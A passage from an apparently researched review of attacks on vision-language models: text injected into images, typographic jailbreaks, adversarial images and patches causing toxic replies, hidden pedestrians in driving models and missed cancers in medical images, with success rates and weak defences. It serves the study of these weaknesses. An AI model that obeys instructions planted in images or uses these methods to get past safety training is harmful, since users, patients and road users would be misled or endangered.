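Cheng and colleagues tested the command effect by asking VLMs about the objects, colours, quantities and sizes in ordinary photographs. They added a written instruction to each photograph to answer with an irrelevant word, such as "sorry". A trial counted as a success only if the whole reply was that word, which never happened with clean photographs. The "sorry" instruction succeeded in 90% of trials on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 69% on LLaVA-1.6-72B, 67% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 60% on GPT-4o.

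When Cheng and colleagues put the target word in the picture without an instruction, it had little effect. This is a weak test of the label effect, because "sorry" is not a plausible name for an object or a colour. Comparing their results with those from the sticky notes gives better evidence that the two effects are separate, since a model can resist one and be highly vulnerable to the other. LLaVA-1.6-7B often chose the word on a note over the object beside it, but it almost never followed the instructions in Cheng and colleagues' pictures. GPT-4o chose the word on only 3% of the notes, but it followed most of the instructions to say "sorry".

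Small models could often copy out the injected instruction exactly when Cheng and colleagues asked them to, but they still ignored it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed it in only 0.3% of trials. This is probably because a model has to be fairly good at following instructions before it will follow one in a picture. But larger models did not always follow the instruction more often. InternVL-2.5 followed it in 26% of trials with 38 billion parameters and in 2% with 78 billion.

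How often the models gave the demanded answer also depended on the word. GPT-4o answered "unknown" in 77% of trials, "murder" in 15% and "suicide" in 0.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "murder" in 48% and "suicide" in 1.5%. Safety training probably suppressed some of the "murder" and "suicide" replies, though it had not taught the models to ignore the injected instruction.

Cheng and colleagues then added a sentence to the user's prompt telling the model to ignore text in the image. The success rate for "sorry" fell to 12% on GPT-4o, 42% on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 50% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

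### When the written request is harmful

In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Cisco researchers Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) studied requests that a model should refuse no matter who makes them. They took 1,000 harmful prompts from a public collection, most of them worded to get past safety training. They gave each prompt to four VLMs, both as typed text and as black type on a white image with a typed request to follow the image. They turned off the hosting service's filters for the three commercial models. GPT-4o judged the replies, and a reply counted as a successful attack if it contained any information useful for the harmful purpose, even with a warning attached.

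This experiment tests jailbreaking, because the user asks the model to follow the instructions in the image. It measures whether a model that refuses a typed request also refuses the same request in a picture. The table gives the success rates.

| How the model received the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |
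| Image, 20-pixel type | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Image, 10-pixel type | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| Image, 8-pixel type | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| Image, 6-pixel type | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| *Distortion test, 20-pixel type:* | | | | |
| No distortion | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Rotated by 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Heavily blurred | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

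The models could not reliably process type as small as 6 pixels. The rates rose steeply up to about 10 pixels and then levelled off. The two measurements for undistorted 20-pixel type differ by as much as 5 points, so small differences elsewhere in the table mean little.

Once the text was legible, Mistral and Qwen3-VL complied with requests shown in an image nearly as often as with typed ones. GPT-4o and Claude complied much less often when the request was in an image. These results go against a common worry that images get harmful requests past safety training, at least for plain type on a white background.

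Part of the gap comes from the prompts, nearly a quarter of which contained strings from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the method that searches for effective combinations of tokens. These prompts succeeded on GPT-4o in 76% of trials as text and 5% as images. The strings depend on their exact tokens, which an image replaces with visual tokens. However, the same prompts succeeded on Qwen3-VL in 72% of trials as text and 73% as images, so the loss of the exact tokens cannot fully explain the gap. Ordinary jailbreak prompts also succeeded less often on Claude as images (21% of trials) than as text (43%).

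Rotating the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the success rate on Claude, Mistral and Qwen3-VL but made no difference on GPT-4o, where the rate was already low. Moderate blur had little effect on Mistral, but heavy blur lowered the rate on every model.

### What the correlation with distance can and cannot show

Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted a way to predict these results without running the attack. They used separate embedding models, which place images and text in one vector space, and measured how far each image of a prompt lay from the typed version:

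d = ‖ u/‖u‖ − v/‖v‖ ‖

Here u is the image vector and v is the text vector. Dividing each vector by its length means that only direction affects the distance. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and about 1.41 if they are at right angles. With one embedding model, the average distance fell from 1.27 for 6-pixel type to 1.09 for 28-pixel type.

Success rates were higher where the distance was smaller. Across the twelve type sizes, the correlation was between −0.71 and −0.93, depending on the VLM and the embedding model, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. In a summary for Cisco's blog, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues suggest using the distance to flag risky images, since it takes little compute.

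Each of these correlations is calculated from twelve averages, one for each type size. They do not show which individual prompts will succeed, and other results in the same study suggest that distance predicts this poorly. Prompts from the GPTFuzz method had the smallest average distance, yet they never succeeded on GPT-4o when presented as images. Prompts from the TAP method had a larger distance and succeeded in 38% of trials.

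A correlation also cannot show that a shorter distance causes the attack to succeed. Larger type is easier to read, which could both bring the image closer to the text and let the model act on the request. Above 12 pixels, the distance kept shrinking but the success rates stayed about the same, so much of the correlation comes from the smallest, least legible type.

Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, therefore tried to reduce the distance directly by making small changes to the pixels of degraded images to bring them closer to the typed prompt. They did this without using the target VLMs. A post in Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels* series gives results for 50 prompts that had succeeded as text on both GPT-4o and Claude but failed on both as degraded images. After the changes, the success rate rose from 0% to 28% on Claude for heavily blurred images,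 and from 0% to 16% on GPT-4o for images rotated by 90 degrees.

The replies suggest two reasons for the increase. The models could read more of the images, and in some cases they refused less often. Claude's empty replies to the 50 blurred images fell from 39 to 14. Its refusals of rotated images fell from 27 to 19, which Cisco attributes partly to a change in the model's safety decision. However, attacks did not always succeed when the model could read the image. With 6-pixel type, GPT-4o's reading failures fell from 35 to 10, but its refusals rose from 10 to 28, and only one more attack succeeded.

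This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the images. But the changes affected legibility and distance together, so the experiment does not separate their effects. The researchers had also chosen prompts that failed the first time. If a model's replies vary between runs, some of those prompts would have succeeded on a second attempt with the same image.

### Optimised patches that resemble text

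The Cisco experiment began with words and optimised the pixels around them. Optimisation that starts without words sometimes produces shapes like letters. Bailey and colleagues saw this in 2023 in patches they had trained to work anywhere in a picture. Many contained words from the sentence the attack was meant to produce, including "download" and "guide". One also had a downward arrow and what looked like the Windows logo. Patches trained for a fixed position did not develop such features.

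Bailey and colleagues suggest that a patch in a fixed position can exploit quirks of the model that exist only at that position. A moving patch has to use features that the model processes the same way everywhere, such as words. The moving patches also resist random noise, which leaves large letters readable to a person. This fits the idea that the letters produce the effect, but any other large, simple shape might survive noise just as well.

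In October 2026, *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) described patches trained to stop a model from marking a person's position in a picture. Patches trained on five small VLMs had features resembling text, while those trained on six object detectors had fine, repetitive patterns. Unlike the earlier patches, these were not trained to make the VLMs write particular words, so the text-like features were not copies of a target sentence.

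Liang and colleagues put each patch on the person, whose position differed from picture to picture. That fits Bailey and colleagues' explanation, but the detector patches moved around in the same way and did not come to resemble text. The difference may come from the VLMs' training on pictures with captions. If so, some patches exploit the same sensitivity to words as a handwritten note does, and the two routes are less distinct than their definitions suggest.

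Both teams identified the shapes by eye, and people easily see letters in irregular patterns. Neither team tested what effect the shapes have. One test would be to remove them and leave the rest of the patch intact. Another would be to write the same words plainly in the same place and compare the success rates.

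## When do these attacks produce toxic text?

Vision-language models produce toxic text most readily when the text prompt is already hostile or asks for something harmful. In those cases, an altered image can make toxic output much more frequent. There is much less evidence about ordinary questions, and almost none about patches.

### Safety training and unfamiliar images

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests using examples that are mostly text. An image adds visual tokens to the context, and an unusual image may put the model in an internal state that this training never covered. The model may then answer as if it had no safety training. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) credits the theory behind this to Wei and colleagues, who used the term "mismatched generalization" to mean that a model's abilities extend further to new kinds of input than its safety training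 does.

According to *VLM-Guard* (2025), harmful and harmless requests look clearly different inside a text-only model, but adding an image blurs the distinction. It attributes this to the modality gap. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) found that models with a larger gap were more likely to respond unsafely to harmful prompts. This is a correlation, and the models may differ in other ways.

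A more direct test is to give a model the same request in visual and textual form. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) disguised harmful requests with either a visual or a textual cipher. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the attack succeeded in 40.9% of trials with the visual cipher and 10.7% with the textual one.

Other comparisons suggest that images are not a weak point in general. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), professional testers wrote 726 prompts by hand in matching pairs, one text-only and one with images. Human raters found harm in 27% of GPT-5's replies to prompts with images and 26% of its replies to text. The figures were 19% and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 50% and 60% for Pixtral Large. In Cisco's experiment, typed requests succeeded more often than the same requests in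 pictures.

Not every added image undoes safety training, either. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, sent 313 harmful requests to GPT-4o. The attack success rate was 1.3% for the requests alone, 0.0% with an unrelated ordinary image and 28.4% with an image built for the attack. This is consistent with the leading account, since ordinary images are familiar input. But unless there is an independent way to tell which images are unfamiliar, the account can explain any result.

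The picture's content may also matter. When Chen and colleagues replaced scenes related to the request with scenes made for other requests, keeping the measured level of visual detail the same, the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B fell by 12 percentage points. They found no significant effect on the other four models in their main comparison.

### The 2023 experiments

Two studies from June 2023 showed that altered images could make VLMs write toxic text. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) tested three models whose weights they could fully access: MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, both built on Vicuna, and a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat. They gave each model 1,225 text prompts from the public RealToxicityPrompts collection, chosen because they tend to draw toxic continuations.

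Two automatic classifiers, Perspective API and Detoxify, scored the replies from 0 to 1 on six attributes, such as threats and sexual or obscene language. A reply counted as toxic if it scored above 0.5 on any of them. Qi and colleagues also gave MiniGPT-4 a separate set of 40 harmful instructions and checked ten replies to each by hand to see whether it complied. The table gives the results for MiniGPT-4, with the hand-checked categories in the last four columns.

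| Input | Toxic (Perspective) | Toxic (Detoxify) | Attacks on identity | Disinformation | Violence or crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 34.8% | 29.1% | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Altered image, ε = 16/255 | 53.6% | 46.4% | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Altered image, ε = 32/255 | 59.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Altered image, ε = 64/255 | 67.2% | 61.4% | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
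| Image with no limit | 66.0% | 61.0% | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised text | 54.8% | 49.2% | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The strongest images also raised the share of outputs that Perspective scored as toxic, from 34.2% to 61.3% on InstructBLIP and from 9.2% to 52.3% on LLaVA. LLaVA's language model had the most thorough safety training of the three, which probably explains its low starting rate but did not prevent the increase. The images also made MiniGPT-4 comply with kinds of requests that the optimisation had not targeted.

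The last row allows a fair comparison between pixels and text, because the model, test prompts, goal and measures are the same. The best image produced more toxic replies than the optimised text (67.2% against 54.8%), but an image with ε = 16/255 did about as well as the text. The text had no limit on how strange it could look, and finding it took roughly 12 times as much computation. Qi and colleagues warn that better search methods might narrow the gap. Their text was also a learned string of tokens, not a readable instruction, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary prompt injection.

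In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make models use a particular toxic word or phrase in harmless conversations. Altered images succeeded in every trial on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. The results table gives no rate for clean images, though a normal reply would rarely contain the chosen word or phrase. These results are better evidence than the RealToxicityPrompts results that an innocent user could receive abuse. However, the researchers ran each attack against a conversation they already knew, so the 100% rate does not show that one image would work whatever the user asked.

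Carlini and colleagues also tried two methods of attacking with text. The better one succeeded in at most 8% of trials on Vicuna, which had safety training, and up to 61% on LLaMA, which did not. To check whether safety training protected the model against text but not images, they built test cases on an older model, GPT-2, each with a text that an exhaustive search had already shown to work. The better method solved only 11% of them, so the text attacks were failing even where success was possible. The researchers predicted that stronger text attacks would break safety training too, and the 82% jailbreak rate for optimised text in *Image Hijacks* supports that prediction. Images may have looked like a special weakness in 2023 partly because they were easier to optimise than text.

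### Can a harmless prompt end in harmful text?

Many of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are already abusive, so an image might only encourage a model to continue in the same tone. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. They first used a clean image and started the model's answer with text of varying toxicity. The models almost never continued the least toxic openings harmfully, but did so about 20% of the time with the most toxic ones.

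They then compared two types of altered image, one made with Qi and colleagues' method and one of a new type. They took the test prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and four collections of harmful requests, including AdvBench. Detoxify rates 71% of the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts as openly toxic, but only 1.5–4% of those from the other four collections. The table shows the share of InstructBLIP's replies that each of four automatic judges counted as harmful.

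| Prompts and judge | Clean image | Earlier type of image | New type of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RealToxicityPrompts:* | | | |
| Perspective API | 29.4% | 51.6% | 75.0% |
| Detoxify | 31.6% | 54.4% | 75.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 23.0% | 34.3% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.0% | 43.6% | 56.4% |
| *AdvBench:* | | | |
| Perspective API | 1.2% | 4.8% | 43.5% |
| Detoxify | 0.6% | 7.8% | 44.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.1% | 77.9% | 83.6% |
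| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 48.3% | 76.4% |

By Perspective's scores, the new type of image had a large effect on AdvBench, where the prompts contain few crude words, while the earlier type had little. On LLaVA-1.5, both types reached 64% on RealToxicityPrompts, but on AdvBench the new type reached 15% and the earlier type 1%. This supports the view that much of the toxicity measured in 2023 depended on hostile wording in the prompt.

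"Benign" in the study's title refers to the text that Kim and colleagues used when making the images, not to the test prompts. Most of those prompts still asked for harmful material, but without swearing. The study therefore shows that a reply can contain abuse when the prompt does not. It does not show that harmless questions lead to harmful text, because it did not test everyday requests such as describing a holiday photo.

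### Rude sentences and usable harm

The judges in the table gave very different results for the same replies. With a clean image, Perspective flagged 1.2% of the replies to AdvBench, while Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text safe or unsafe, flagged 62.1%. GPT-4o flagged 14.3%, but Kim and colleagues counted only replies to which it gave the worst possible score. InstructBLIP probably complied with many of the requests in polite language, which a toxicity classifier like Perspective is not designed to catch. Llama Guard may also have flagged some harmless replies.

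A toxicity classifier responds to hostile wording, so it can give a low score to polite instructions for a crime and a high score to an insult that offers no practical help. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, the optimised text made MiniGPT-4's replies more toxic, but compliance with requests about violence and crime fell from 50% to 24%.

The overall toxicity rate also does not show how severe the replies were. Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, repeated the 2023 test with images optimised without access to gradients. On LLaVA, images with ε = 16/255 raised the share of toxic replies from 9.2% to 61.4%. Most of the increase was swearing and general rudeness, since Perspective found profanity in 49.2% of the replies, threats in 4.5% and severe toxicity in 2.4%.

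Carlini and colleagues used a cruder measure and counted any reply containing the chosen word as a success. In a few of their text-attack trials, Vicuna produced the word and then said it was joking or called the language inappropriate.

Judges that assess compliance also make errors. The automatic judge in Chen and colleagues' study matched human labels on 80% of replies, and a judge from another developer gave success rates that differed by up to 18 points. *Seeing the Threat* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) proposes a finer scale, which first sorts replies by whether they ignore, refuse or carry out the instruction, then rates how far each reply serves the harmful aim. The paper also identifies partial refusals, in which the model declines but still gives useful help.

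### Toxic replies to injected words

Injected words produce a toxic reply only if the model continues them or complies with them. With no attack on the image, MiniGPT-4's replies to the RealToxicityPrompts openings were toxic about a third of the time and LLaVA's about a tenth, which gives some idea of how often models continue hostile text. But those openings were the user's whole text prompt. If the hostile sentence were on a web page or a sign, the model would also have the user's own question to answer, so the sentence would probably have less effect.

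Studies of harmful instructions are mostly jailbreak tests, which measure whether a model complies, not whether its output is toxic. *Text2VLM* (2025) found that models refused harmful prompts less often when part of the prompt was in an image, especially for medical requests. The models already did badly on the text-only versions of its other test sets.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, plainly written harmful requests inside images succeeded in 0% of trials on GPT-4o, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 73% on GLM-4.1V-Thinking. Disguising the writing raised the success rate to 81–83% on GPT-4o, but the rate on Claude stayed at 2% or below. The disguise evidently prevented GPT-4o from refusing the requests but left it able to follow them.

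The closest test with innocent questions is Cheng and colleagues' experiment with one-word answers, in which GPT-4o sometimes replied "murder". That reply is out of place but not abusive. None of these figures can be compared with the toxicity rates for altered images, because the models and measures differ.

### The missing evidence on patches

All the toxicity rates for altered images so far come from changes to the whole image. Patch studies have measured other outcomes. Ai and colleagues, for example, checked only whether the model's output changed or matched a preset text.

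Patches can probably produce abusive text. The patches in *Image Hijacks* could make a model output a fixed sentence, and an attacker with the same access could choose an abusive one. Safety training might make that harder, since a hostile target sentence scored lower than a neutral one in *Pandora's Box*. Neither result shows whether a patch can make a model's replies more toxic in general, as Qi and colleagues' images did.

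### Newer models

Few researchers have repeated the toxicity tests on recent models. *STARE* (2026) comes closest, using Detoxify with the same 0.5 threshold. Its attack images made 13.6% of GPT-5.4's replies toxic, compared with 4.8% for a simpler baseline, and the rate on Gemini was 16.0%. The images came from an image generator rather than from perturbing existing photographs, and the prompts differed from the 2023 set, so the lower rates do not prove that models have become safer.

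There is more evidence on harmful compliance. In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks on open models and tried them on commercial models current in June 2026. Three of their five methods put harmful text inside the image. These succeeded in 71–85% of trials on GPT-5.5, 15–78% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 37–66% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the method. Another method, the most similar to the 2023 attacks, pairs an optimised image with a rewritten prompt. It succeeded in 49%, 39% and 38% of trials on the same three models, respectively. The test does not separate the effect of the image from that of the rewritten prompt.

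Gallivanone and colleagues treat these rates as relative because they depend on one automatic judge. They counted empty replies as refusals, and the Claude models returned many more of these than the GPT models did, probably because of content filters. Even successful attacks rarely produced a direct and complete answer. More often, the harmful material was mixed with harmless context in a longer reply.

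## When do they produce misleading answers?

A misleading answer is a false one that serves the attacker's aim, and it usually reads like a normal reply. Because aims vary, many researchers choose a false answer in advance and count how often the model gives it.

Making a model describe an image wrongly is much easier than making it give a particular wrong description. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* compares the two goals on four small open models, using slight changes to the whole image. With the smallest changes tested, the models misdescribed the picture in at least 93% of trials, but described the picture the attacker had chosen in only 2–41%. Larger changes raised the highest success rate for the second goal to only 47%. The researchers had paired the pictures at random, so a trial might require a model to describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. An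 attacker would probably do better with a false description closer to the real picture, and one who only wants to hide something may not care what the model reports instead.

### A wrong location

Some VLMs can locate an object by writing the coordinates of a box around it, which a robot or vehicle may then use to plan its movements. Liang and colleagues measured how often their person-hiding patches worked on five VLMs of at most 4 billion parameters each, and on six object detectors, which are networks built only to find objects. They trained a separate patch for each model, with full access to its weights, and tested it on 331 new pictures containing one person each.

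A patch also covers part of the person, which could make a model fail even if the pattern had no effect. Liang and colleagues therefore first covered the same area with a plain grey square, and kept only the pictures in which the model still found the person. Their measure is the share of those pictures in which the patch made the model fail:

conditional attack success rate = (found under the grey square but not under the patch) ÷ (found under the grey square)

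A model counts as finding the person if the area shared by its box and the correct box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

The rates ranged from 9.2% to 57.7% for the VLMs and from 18.2% to 78.3% for the detectors. Since the ranges overlap so much, replacing a detector with a VLM does not reliably make a system harder to attack.

A model can fail by returning no box, a box on the patch, or a box somewhere else. The table gives the rates for the VLMs. In each cell, the first figure is for the 331 pictures and the second is for street photographs taken from a moving vehicle. Small differences in the totals are due to rounding.

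| Model | All failures | No box | Box on patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2% / 9.6% | 0.7% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 0.3% | 8.1% / 9.3% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3% / 5.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 5.2% / 1.1% | 9.1% / 4.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1% / 39.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 1.5% / 0.9% | 18.7% / 38.8% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2% / 15.4% | 53.4% / 8.9% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 1.9% / 6.3% |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7% / 35.4% | 56.7% / 4.6% | 0.0% / 1.3% | 1.0% / 29.5% |

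The type of failure depended largely on how the model writes its answer. PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3 start a box with a special token. The patches made that token less likely, and without it the model returns no box. The other three models write coordinates as ordinary text and nearly always return some box, so a patch could only move it.

The three models with the lowest rates may therefore seem robust partly because the attack suited them badly. The rates also depended on the wording of the request. With the same patch but different requests, MiniCPM's rate rose from 9.2% to between 20% and 43%, while InternVL3's fell from 57.7% to between 28% and 46%. When Liang and colleagues required a much closer match between the boxes (0.9 instead of 0.5), Qwen3-VL's rate rose from 20.1% to 95.6%. The patch evidently changed most of the model's boxes, though often only slightly.

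Liang and colleagues argue that a wrong box is more dangerous than no box. If a model returns nothing, the software that depends on it can recognise a failure and respond, for example by slowing down. A wrong box looks like a correct one, and these VLMs attach no confidence score to it. A box on the patch may be the worst case, because it directs the system to something the attacker carries. It is also about the size of the patch, so a system that judges distance from box size will get the distance wrong. However, the argument holds only if the software expects to find a person. If the software is checking whether anyone is in the road, it cannot distinguish a missed person from an empty road.

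On the street photographs, InternVL3 failed less often overall but returned many more wrong boxes. Its result is less certain than the others because it found the person under the grey square in only 305 of the 999 photographs. Two of the detectors also shifted towards wrong boxes.

Liang and colleagues designed the patches to be printable but tested them only digitally, so the rates do not measure how well the patches would work in front of a camera. The attacker also aimed only to make the person disappear, so when a box landed somewhere else, the attacker had not chosen the location.

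### A wrong description

Driving VLMs describe the road in words and recommend what the car should do. A readable sign can redirect such a vehicle, but a patch with no legible text can also mislead it. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three driving models in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scene, a pedestrian was crossing in front of the car, and the patch was on a bus shelter's advertising panel. In the other, the car was on a highway with a concrete barrier on its right, and the patch was on a billboard.

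The attacker wanted the model to call the road clear and recommend accelerating in the first scene, and to recommend turning right, towards the barrier, in the second. Fernandez and colleagues checked the model's advice every half second as the car approached. They also searched its descriptions for words related to the pedestrian or the barrier. The table gives the share of frames in which the model gave the unsafe advice the attacker wanted, and the share in which it mentioned the hazard without and with the patch.

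| Model | Unsafe advice, crossing | Unsafe advice, highway | Pedestrian mentioned | Barrier mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3% → 21.2% | 88.5% → 47.9% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7% → 34.8% | 91.2% → 58.3% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6% → 48.2% | 87.4% → 52.1% |

Without the patch, the models gave unsafe advice in 3.8–6.3% of frames. With it, they often fluently described a clear road and left out the pedestrian.

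With the patch present, the model sometimes recommended a dangerous action even when it mentioned the danger. On the highway, LeapVAD mentioned the barrier in 52.1% of frames and recommended turning towards it in 81.7%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so it must have done both in at least a third of frames. However, the keyword search used to count mentions also counts "there is no barrier" as a mention.

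Fernandez and colleagues also compared each description with the one the same model gave without the patch. The similarity in meaning was 0.49–0.67, where 1 means identical. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two descriptions of the same unaltered scene would be. The missing pedestrians are clearer evidence that the descriptions had become false.

The attacks worked best at 10–25 metres, where the car has to decide whether to brake or steer. A patch farther away covers few pixels, while a very close one looks distorted or is partly out of view. On Dolphins, success peaked at 88.9% at 15 metres. LeapVAD resisted the attacks better at close range, perhaps because it has a separate step for identifying important objects, which becomes easier as they fill more of the picture.

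Unsafe advice typically lasted six to eight frames in a row, or at least three seconds, so a system that waited for the same advice on several frames would often accept it.

The study does not establish which design is safest. In its analysis by distance, OmniDrive was the most vulnerable model and LeapVAD the most robust, but OmniDrive had the lowest attack success rate over both scenes combined (73.5%, compared with 75.0% for LeapVAD and 76.0% for Dolphins). The differences between these combined rates are within the reported margins of error. Like Liang and colleagues, Fernandez and colleagues did not test a real patch in front of a real camera.

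### A wrong expert judgement

A reader without medical training cannot see that a tumour is missing from a report on a scan, as they could with a pedestrian missing from a description. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether injected text could make a model overlook cancer. The study used images from 18 patients with confirmed malignant lesions, three for each of six image types: CT, MRI and ultrasound images of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and microscope slides.

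Clusmann and colleagues injected an instruction to name the organ but report it as healthy. They put the instruction in the typed prompt, in the medical image, or in another image sent just before it. A physician checked whether each answer reported the lesion. The table gives the share of answers that missed the lesion, over a total of 594 attacks.

| Model | Without injected text | With injected text |
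|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

An attack can cause fewer additional misses in a model that already misses 41% of lesions without one. Clusmann and colleagues therefore define the attack success rate as the increase in missed lesions, which was largest on GPT-4o, at 67 percentage points. They also tried reminding the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model check the first answer. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly, with the ethical reminder reducing successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%.

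All 18 patients had cancer, so the experiment could not test whether injected text also causes false alarms. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested for both missed findings and false alarms by overlaying short clips of surgery with a false status message, styled as the output of an automatic bleeding detector. When bleeding was visible, a message saying there was none lowered the accuracy of four models from 80–100% to 42–77%. When there was no bleeding, a message reporting some lowered accuracy from 70–97% to 3–67%.

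The message contained no instruction, so this is the label effect. It appeared even when the picture should have been easy to judge. Qwen2.5-VL recognised the bleeding in every unaltered clip, but in only 42% of clips with the false message. Across eight kinds of surgical task, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant of the four models, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 50% when the false text stayed on screen throughout. False text in a single frame lowered it to 71–73%.

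Newer models can still be misled. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on close-up images of 26 melanomas and 26 harmless moles. They added one word, the opposite of the true diagnosis, to the picture, the image file's metadata, or both. Accuracy fell from 58–62% to 0–2%. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same or rose, and they gave the same wrong answer 98–100% of the time when asked again.

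This was a worst case, because the attacker has to know the true diagnosis to choose the opposite word. The models were also only slightly better than chance before the attack. When a model can extract little from an image, relying on a written label is reasonable, since most labels on medical images are correct. The near-total collapse therefore may not occur on images that a model can judge well, although the surgical results suggest that good vision helps only in part.

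Labels can have the same effect when nobody intends an attack. Pathologists often write on glass slides. In a survey of five German institutions, 18% of slides had pen marks, and two-thirds of those had readable text. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues added correct or incorrect handwritten findings to slides and asked three models to make the same findings themselves. Accuracy was 84–100% with correct labels and 0% on every model with incorrect ones. An attacker could exploit this, but a misplaced label or a clerical error would produce the same false report.

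### When a second check repeats the error

A developer might try to catch such errors by giving the model a tool that examines the image separately. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, tested this with a skin-cancer agent built on two open VLMs. Its tool searches a collection of diagnosed cases for pictures similar to the patient's and returns the most common diagnosis among them. The VLM sees this result before giving its own answer.

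False text in the picture misled the tool as well as the VLM. When the tool cropped the picture to the lesion before searching, the text stayed large enough for it to process, and the tool and the VLM reached the same wrong diagnosis in 55% of cases. When the tool shrank the whole picture instead, the text was mostly too small to affect the search, and they did so in 35% of cases. Paul and colleagues also tested text of the same size and contrast with no medical meaning. It did not shift the search towards either diagnosis, so the effect came from the meaning of the false text, not from its covering part of the skin.

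The tool slightly improved the diagnosis of clean pictures but made the attack more effective. Under attack, the agent's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cancerous and non-cancerous cases) fell from 77% to 25% when the tool cropped the picture first, while that of the VLMs without tools fell from 74% to 38%. Comparing the two diagnoses could not catch cases where both were wrong, because two wrong answers always agree when the only choices are "cancer" and "not cancer".

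Stated confidence stayed high, at 86%, as in Güler and colleagues' study. But repeating the question was more useful here because the answers became less consistent under attack, with an average of 71% matching the most common answer. The difference between the studies may come from the models, the wording of the injected text, or how randomly each system picks its words.

### How precisely the attacker controls the lie

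An attacker who uses text can simply write the false claim. But in a test with two possible diagnoses, every wrong answer is the one the attacker wanted, so a high success rate is weak evidence that the attack can produce a specific error. Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues provide better evidence in their pathology study. In one test, they put the logo of an invented ovarian cancer centre on prostate cancer slides, and vice versa, and let the models choose among five cancers. Accuracy fell to 0–9%. The models rarely picked any of the three cancers that matched neither the slide nor the logo, so they were following the logo and not just making more errors.

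Text can also change one part of an answer while barely affecting the rest. Güler and colleagues asked for seven other details, such as the patient's age and the lesion's place on the body. Average accuracy on these was 46% without the injected word and 44% with it, so a doctor reading the report would see no sudden drop in quality elsewhere to suggest that something was wrong. Accuracy fell significantly only for the lesion's size, possibly because size is related to whether a mole looks cancerous.

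The false message in the surgical videos affected more of the answer. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before deciding, those assessments also became less accurate. They conclude that the message disrupts the model's perception of the scene. The model may instead reach "no bleeding" early and write the intermediate steps to match, since written reasoning does not necessarily show how a model reached its answer. Either way, the injected text seems to alter details related to its claim, such as blood flow, more than unrelated ones, such as a patient's age.

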